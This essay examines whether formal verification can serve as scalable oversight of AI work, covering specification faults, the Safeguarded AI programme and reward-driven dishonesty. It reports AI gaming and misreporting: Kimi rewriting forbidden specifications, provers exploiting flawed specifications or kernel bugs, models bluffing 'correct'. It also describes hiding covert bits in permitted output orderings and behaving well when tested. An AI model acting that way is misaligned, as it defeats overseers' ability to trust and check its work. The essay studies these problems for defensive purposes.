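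Some measurements of AI-written specifications depend heavily on the prover's ability. Yang and colleagues tested whether specifications accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, using about 756 correct examples and ten wrong ones per exercise. An AI system had to prove each acceptance in Rocq. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28% of the exercises. But it could confirm only 30% of the specifications that experts had written and reviewed, so a perfect set of specifications might not have scored much higher than Gemini's.

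Weak specifications remain common with smaller models. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) tested assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. Assertions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.89 for valid syntax and 0.63 for holding on correct programs, but only 0.26 for detecting deliberately introduced bugs.

Users often ask an AI to verify existing code, which may be wrong. According to *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models that received both a task description and a faulty program sometimes wrote specifications that reproduced the fault or were too weak to expose it. More elaborate prompts did not remove the problem. A model can also quietly alter the code to fit its specification, and *Spec-Harness* (2026) criticizes existing methods for not checking for this. In early runs,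 Sosso and colleagues caught Kimi adding hypotheses to theorems and rewriting specifications it was not allowed to change.

### What to expect from AI-written verified code

The hope is that a user will read a short specification and leave the program and its proof to the machine. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formal proofs have become about 10,000 times cheaper. He starts from a 2005 estimate of 40 hours per textbook page and assumes that research takes 20 times as long. That gives 132,800 hours for OpenAI's 166-page paper, which the company verified in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, he compares human hours with computer hours, and the Lean code departs from the paper in places. Even if he is wrong by a factor of 100, people can now afford proofs that nobody would have paid for before. Cook suggests proving that a company's security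 policies are consistent, or that a smart contract (a program that carries out an agreement automatically) limits someone's liability to a certain sum.

Some specialists in formal methods warn that AI can write formal code as carelessly as any other code. They add that the user has to decide how much of the system the specification should cover. A specification for the controller of a nuclear reactor could include the compiler, the chip and the physics of the reactor, but it would be so long that checking it would become a new problem. If the specification assumes nothing about the controller's surroundings, the theorem holds however they behave, but the property that matters may depend on their behaviour.

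One reply is that developers should write the software in Lean from the start. This would remove the risk of a faulty translation from Python, and the compiler would be no more of a risk than in any other language. The difficulty is mainly practical, because most programmers, libraries and AI models work with languages such as Python and TypeScript and are unlikely to switch soon. Writing in Lean also would not address the gap between what people want and what the specification says.

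The specialists also disagree about how well proof assistants can withstand provers that try to cheat. Some think that an AI system with an incentive to get a proof accepted has many ways to cheat, through soundness bugs and the code that Lean files can run. Others answer that proof assistants are closer than any other software to withstanding such a prover, and that developers could close the remaining holes if they made it a priority. The kernel bugs of July 2026 support both sides, since they were real but the developers fixed them quickly.

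Writing the most important statements by hand, with as little help from AI as possible, is a practical way to make sure that any errors are accidents and not the prover's choice, but the CLEVER audit suggests that this is not enough. People wrote and reviewed those 161 specifications by hand, and about half were faulty. The errors were accidental, but the provers still succeeded more often where an error had made the task easier. AI systems found nearly all of the errors when asked to compare each specification with the task description, so it is probably better for a person to write the specification and for several models, none of which has to prove anything about it, to look for mistakes. Software needs this review more often than mathematics does, because a payment system's specification changes whenever the company adds a feature, while the definition of the Riemann hypothesis needed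 vetting only once.

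## Does formal verification solve the oversight problem or move it to the specification?

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years, and the reader could still miss a mistake. The mathematicians who vouched for the result instead read its one-line statement and definitions, and relied on proof checkers to verify the proof.

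The same difficulty arises wherever AI systems do work that people could not have done themselves. Someone has to decide whether to rely on a program, design or plan that they cannot follow step by step. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to do this as AI systems become more capable.

### The case for checking only the statement

Brando Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, presents formal verification as a method of scalable oversight. A colleague had warned him that models write text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and move on. Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, replied that in mathematics nobody has to keep up. The kernel checks the long argument, and a person checks only that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. His case rests on four premises:

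- The check does not depend on trusting the author of the proof.
- The statement is far shorter than the proof.
- People can judge whether the statement says what they meant.
- A formal statement can express the task that people want done.

If all four premises hold, people can oversee an author of any ability by reading short statements. Miranda takes the last premise further than most, and sees no reason in principle why a rich enough formal language could not express even the structure of what people mean by love.

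### Relying on the checker instead of the author

A stranger can prove that 8,051 is not prime by naming its factors, 83 and 97. Finding them may have taken a long search, but anyone can confirm them with a single multiplication, whatever the stranger's motives. A Lean proof works the same way on a larger scale. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that contains no AI.

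Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still an appeal to authority. He believes such results himself. But he follows the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes in seeing a proof as a dialogue between someone who wants to establish a claim and a sceptic who resists it, and he finds a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for the human sceptic. Most people who accept a Lean proof do rely on the kernels' developers and on whoever ran the check, but that reliance is the same for every proof, and people can examine the kernels in advance. Friedman's objection is stronger as a point about understanding, which a certificate does not provide.

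A skilled prover might still find a kernel bug, as the Collatz case showed. The code around a checker can also have bugs. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for the answers of untrusted solvers. No person read the parsers, which turn a text file into a problem. If a parser misreads the file, the checker will correctly confirm an answer to a different problem. The paper recommends testing any two trusted components that read the same text against each other. It also recommends verifying the step that prints the verdict, because a sound checker can still print the wrong verdict.

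### How much there is to read

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is plainly shorter than any proof would be. The advantage of reading the statement instead of the proof shrinks as the definitions behind the statement grow, as with the 5,600 lines for the classification of finite simple groups. For small programs it can disappear. The specification for removing an element from an array, described earlier, has three conditions, but in Lean the program is a single call, `l.eraseIdx k`, so a reader would do better to read the program. The advantage returns when a program has a simple purpose and a complicated method, as a very fast sorting program does.

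The reader must also examine whatever the proof assumes. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) lists what a proof about software depends on: a property, a model, assumptions, simplifications, and a match between the formal version and the system in use. The paper argues, fairly, that these boundaries make the evidence meaningful, but they also add to what the reader must examine. Miranda acknowledges this when he says that a person must keep in mind the definitions and assumptions as well as the statement.

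Sharing definitions reduces the checking time per theorem. If checking the definitions takes *D* hours and *N* theorems use them, each theorem takes *D*/*N* hours plus the time to check its own statement. Thousands of theorems use Mathlib's basic definitions, so *D*/*N* is small, but for the specification of one company's payment system *N* is 1, and the full *D* hours go to a single theorem.

### Whether readers notice a bad statement

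Miranda says that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. The audits described earlier found faults in about 40% of miniF2F's statements and half of CLEVER's specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. So people can recognize a bad statement once someone points out the fault, but they often miss it on their own.

A more capable prover does not by itself make a statement harder to check. The Riemann hypothesis is no harder to read when an AI system has proved it. Checking gets harder when the system also writes the definitions, because the reader then has to learn unfamiliar notions from the system whose work is under review. It would get harder still if AI systems began to propose new theories, because the main results would concern objects that nobody else has defined.

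*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a method meant to make specifications easier to judge. An AI agent interviews the user, records what they want, and writes the specification before the code, because a specification written afterwards only describes what the code happens to do. Along with the program, the proof and the tests, the agent supplies formal certificates that restate the specification in simpler terms. A machine can check these certificates against the specification, which it cannot do with an English summary. The user still has to judge whether the certificates cover everything they wanted.

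Some checks do not depend on the specification. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), AI agents wrote security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The encoder for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme, had a defect because its specification did not match the published standard. The paper reports that test vectors, trials with other programs and human review of specifications caught what the proofs had missed. Test vectors, which are sample inputs with known outputs, can expose a faulty specification because they are produced independently of it.

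*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* suggests that standards bodies publish their standards in a formal language, so that nobody has to translate them. This would remove one source of error, but the reviews done for the paper also found defects in the published standards themselves. A shared formal standard would at least have many readers who could notice such defects.

### Aims that resist formal statement

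It is easy to write a theorem that an AI assistant is always helpful:

```
theorem assistant_helpful (r : Request) :
    Helpful r (reply r)
```

The statement is short, and the only hard part is defining `Helpful`. Someone could define a helpful reply as one that the user rates at least four out of five. Flattering or confidently wrong replies might then count as helpful, and a system that chose its replies to satisfy the definition would have reason to produce them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

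Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who advocate formal guarantees for AI, acknowledge the problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, using the example of requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world that the specification would have to include. Requiring only that the system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would mean extracting beliefs from a neural network, which nobody can do reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

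One alternative is to learn what people want from their choices. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data leave the answer ambiguous, however much data there is. For example, suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee and coffee over water. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 for tea, coffee and water fit these choices, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. But the two sets disagree when a system must choose between a guaranteed coffee and an even chance of tea or water. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both, so the first set favours the coffee and the second favours the gamble.

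Another approach is to specify something narrower, such as "keep the patient's dose below this limit" instead of "do no harm," which is not a usable specification. A conservative condition, such as a ban on any action outside a fixed list, rules out everything unsafe along with many things that are safe. A whole system is also sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anyone" is a claim about positions and speeds, which mathematics can express.

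Miranda's claim about love concerns what is possible in principle, but oversight needs a definition that people have actually written and agreed on, and that still captures what they want when a capable system optimizes for it. Formal statements can therefore express the task for theorems and many software components, but they currently cannot express "be helpful" or "do no harm".

A program can sometimes score an open-ended task without measuring what the task is meant to achieve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, rates the gap between the score and the aim as small for mathematics problems with a known answer and large for web searches, though a program can score both.

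### What moving the problem is worth

Critics say that formal verification moves the oversight problem without solving it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, told advocates of formal safety guarantees that "you've just moved it around a bit". People who use formal verification often agree. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concedes that its approach "moves trust; it does not remove it". For the method with the recorded interview, the response to this criticism is to accept that only a person can tell whether the specification is what they want.

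Moving the problem can still be a large gain if people judge statements more cheaply and more reliably than they judge the work. Let *e* be the share of items that are faulty, and let each reader miss a fraction *m* of the faulty ones. If *n* readers examine each item independently and reject no good ones, the share of accepted items that are faulty is

*emⁿ* / (*emⁿ* + 1 − *e*).

The table uses invented numbers to show how many readers it takes to bring this share below 1%:

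| What people read | Faulty at the start | Missed by each reader | Hours per reader | Readers needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written proof | 10% | 50% | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Short formal statement | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Short formal statement, after selection | 50% | 20% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Statement with very long definitions | 10% | 50% | 100 | 4 | 400 |

The third row includes the selection effect, which makes bad statements more common among those a prover has proved. One more reader is enough to offset it. The gain disappears in the last row, where the definitions are as hard to read as a proof. It also shrinks if extra readers miss the same errors as the others, such as the forgotten condition *a* ≤ *b*.

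An experiment could replace these numbers with measured ones. Researchers would plant known errors in formal statements and in written proofs, give both to comparable reviewers, and record the time taken and the errors missed. They should repeat this for statements that an AI system has already proved and for statements with long definitions. Existing evidence covers only parts of the comparison. For example, CLEVER's reviewers spent about 15 minutes on each specification and about half the specifications were still faulty, but nobody measured how well the same people would have judged the programs directly.

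The effort of producing the formal proof also counts. According to The Indian Express, Hales put the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture at about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. That much effort made formal verification unattractive for nearly all proofs. AI systems now do most of this work, so reading the statements is a larger share of what remains.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

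Some researchers want to verify the behaviour of AI systems as well as the work they produce. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, call this guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
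- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A heating controller gives a simple example. Let *x* be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose the world model is that the controller halves *x* every minute. The specification is that a room starting within 5 degrees of the target stays within 5 degrees. To prove this, take *V*(*x*) = *x*². After a minute *V* is *x*²/4, which is never more than *x*², so the difference never grows. Engineers call such a *V* a Lyapunov function. The controller might be a neural network, and an AI system might have found *V* after a long search, but anyone can check *V* with a line of algebra.

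But the proof depends on the model. If somebody opens a window in winter, the difference may no longer halve, and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. A system that acts every second for a day takes 86,400 steps, so a 99% guarantee would require an ε of about one in nine million.

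Proponents of formal verification argue that testing cannot show that a system has no faults. Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that it should be illegal to release artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it is for drugs. His team extracted the method that a small neural network had learned for adding numbers, turned it into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

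*Formal Verification is Overrated* makes three objections. Even small models have billions of parameters, far too many for current tools to analyze. A proof about the world also requires a convincing world model, and the speaker would rather people worked directly on what could go wrong and why. Finally, verified software may be valuable, but it will not replace general AI systems at the tasks they do best, so the risks of those systems remain.

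*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay from August 2024, focuses on the world model. It describes a tool that checked a Mars lander's software, but only for faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of two billion atoms, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The essay concludes that nobody will soon prove that a DNA sequence is harmless.

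According to a reply published with the essay, this argument attacks a claim that Dalrymple and colleagues did not make. They had proposed DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which does not require simulating the body. A machine can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences, and someone can prove that the comparison is correct. But this specification is weaker than the one people want, because a new pathogen not on the list would pass. The proof is still worth having if nobody mistakes it for a proof of the stronger specification.

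Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to the charge that their assumptions may be wrong, but it does not show that anyone can write an adequate model. For human behaviour, they suggest a model that allows a set of possible actions and a proof that covers all of them. People will act outside the set if it is too small, but if it is very large, there may be no useful system for which such a proof exists.

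### What became of the British programme

The largest test of these ideas in the sources cited here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple led it at first. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

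By May 2026, when Ammann wrote the revised plan, the programme had cancelled its work on training specialized AI models and moved £18 million to general tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. She now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, and Dalrymple is its technical adviser.

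ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI, and it did not say that the critics of world models were right. In practice, though, the programme moved from physical systems towards software, where specifications are easier to write. Ammann cites a precedent in software, an American defence programme in which verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter.

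The revised plan focuses human attention mainly on specifications. Ammann writes that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people write specifications, draw out unstated requirements and look for counterexamples. Another deals with whose preferences a specification should reflect, since deciding how much risk is acceptable is not a technical question.

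In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple compares an unsafe AI to uranium inside an engineered vessel. As he now describes the approach, the AI works in a container and produces software, perhaps with small neural networks in it, along with proofs that the software meets stated criteria. People take out only what has passed the check, and nobody has to prove that the AI itself is safe.

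The specification also has to limit the choices it leaves to the AI. For example, the earlier specification for sorting a shop's orders by customer doesn't fix the sequence of each customer's orders. If one customer has 20 orders, an untrusted system could hide 61 bits of information in their sequence, enough for seven characters of text. Breaking ties by date and then by order number would leave only one permitted output. According to the podcast's introduction, which an AI model wrote, Dalrymple has in mind specifications with as many as fifty such tiebreakers.

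### From checked mathematics to unchecked tasks

AI systems have now proved theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. This might suggest that they will also be reliable where no checker exists, for instance when they give advice or write a specification. One reason to think so is that training on checkable problems improves more than the skills it tests. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, trained the same small model in two ways. One version practised mathematics problems, and a program rewarded each correct final answer. The other answered ordinary chat requests, and a second model, trained on human preferences, scored the replies. The scores below are percentages:

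| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended replies (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended replies (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with preference scores | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the open-ended scores considerably, so some ability does transfer. But the other training raised them much further, and there is no sign that training on checkable answers gave the model an advantage on unchecked tasks. Another language model judged the open-ended replies, so the scores measure how much that judge liked the replies, not whether they were honest or wise.

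A second argument concerns how AI systems acquire their abilities. In a published *Dialogue* on whether goodness is a natural concept, Dalrymple says he once took AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, as strong evidence that strategic ability can exist without moral ability. He now thinks the most efficient way to build strategic ability in practice involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes it much easier to get a system to act well. The opposing thesis in the exchange is that nobody has yet found a natural concept of goodness. Even if Dalrymple is right, his argument rests on what models learn from people, and a list of verified theorems adds little to it.

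The list is weak evidence because it leaves out the failures. Suppose one system proves 90% of its claims at the first attempt, and another succeeds once in a thousand attempts but can make unlimited attempts. Both can produce the same list of theorems if a checker filters their output, but for a user who asks a single question and has no checker, the first system is right 90% of the time and the second almost never. Google DeepMind's trial on Erdős's problems, described earlier, used no formal check, and most of the solutions that its AI verifier passed were wrong.

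Training with a checker can also reward false answers that the checker cannot test. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a given program was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a test can confirm, or answer "correct", which no finite number of tests can confirm in general. They gave a reward of *b* for every "correct" answer, without checking it, and *r* for a working counterexample.

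A model that calls a faulty program "correct" is bluffing, and it always earns a reward of *b*. If it instead attempts a counterexample, it earns *r* only when the counterexample works, so with success probability *p* it earns *pr* on average. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honest answers would survive training if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of their models found working counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b* for honest answers to earn as much as bluffing.

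The results matched the prediction well. In seven sets of experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, while runs well below that threshold generally did. Rewarding counterexamples too highly also did harm. When *pr* was three times *b*, both programming models labelled about half of the correct programs buggy.

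In one set of logic puzzles where the model had mostly stopped answering honestly, a simple statistical test on its internal activity, fitted before the training, could still identify which answers were true. These were small models, and the experimenters deliberately rewarded unchecked answers. Still, the results show that checking one kind of answer does not make a model honest about another kind, and that the rewards can determine whether it is.

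Dalrymple's advice on such training seems to have changed. In November 2025 he told ARIA that feedback from a trusted kernel is much harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case, and that frontier companies could use the programme's tools to train their models. According to the notes to the 2026 podcast, he now urges companies to stop training on verifiable rewards, and attributes dishonesty in OpenAI's o3 model to verifiers that models could exploit. These positions are compatible if the problem is weak verifiers, but even with a perfect kernel, training rewards only what the formal statements express.

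A delayed check would give better evidence about transfer. Researchers could ask a system for mathematical claims without proofs, along with its confidence in each, without revealing which ones they would later settle in Lean. If about 90% of the claims it gave 90% confidence turned out to be right, its unchecked answers in mathematics would deserve some trust. Forecasts allow a similar test outside mathematics, because events eventually settle them. For much of what people want from an assistant, such as good career advice, no comparable later check exists.
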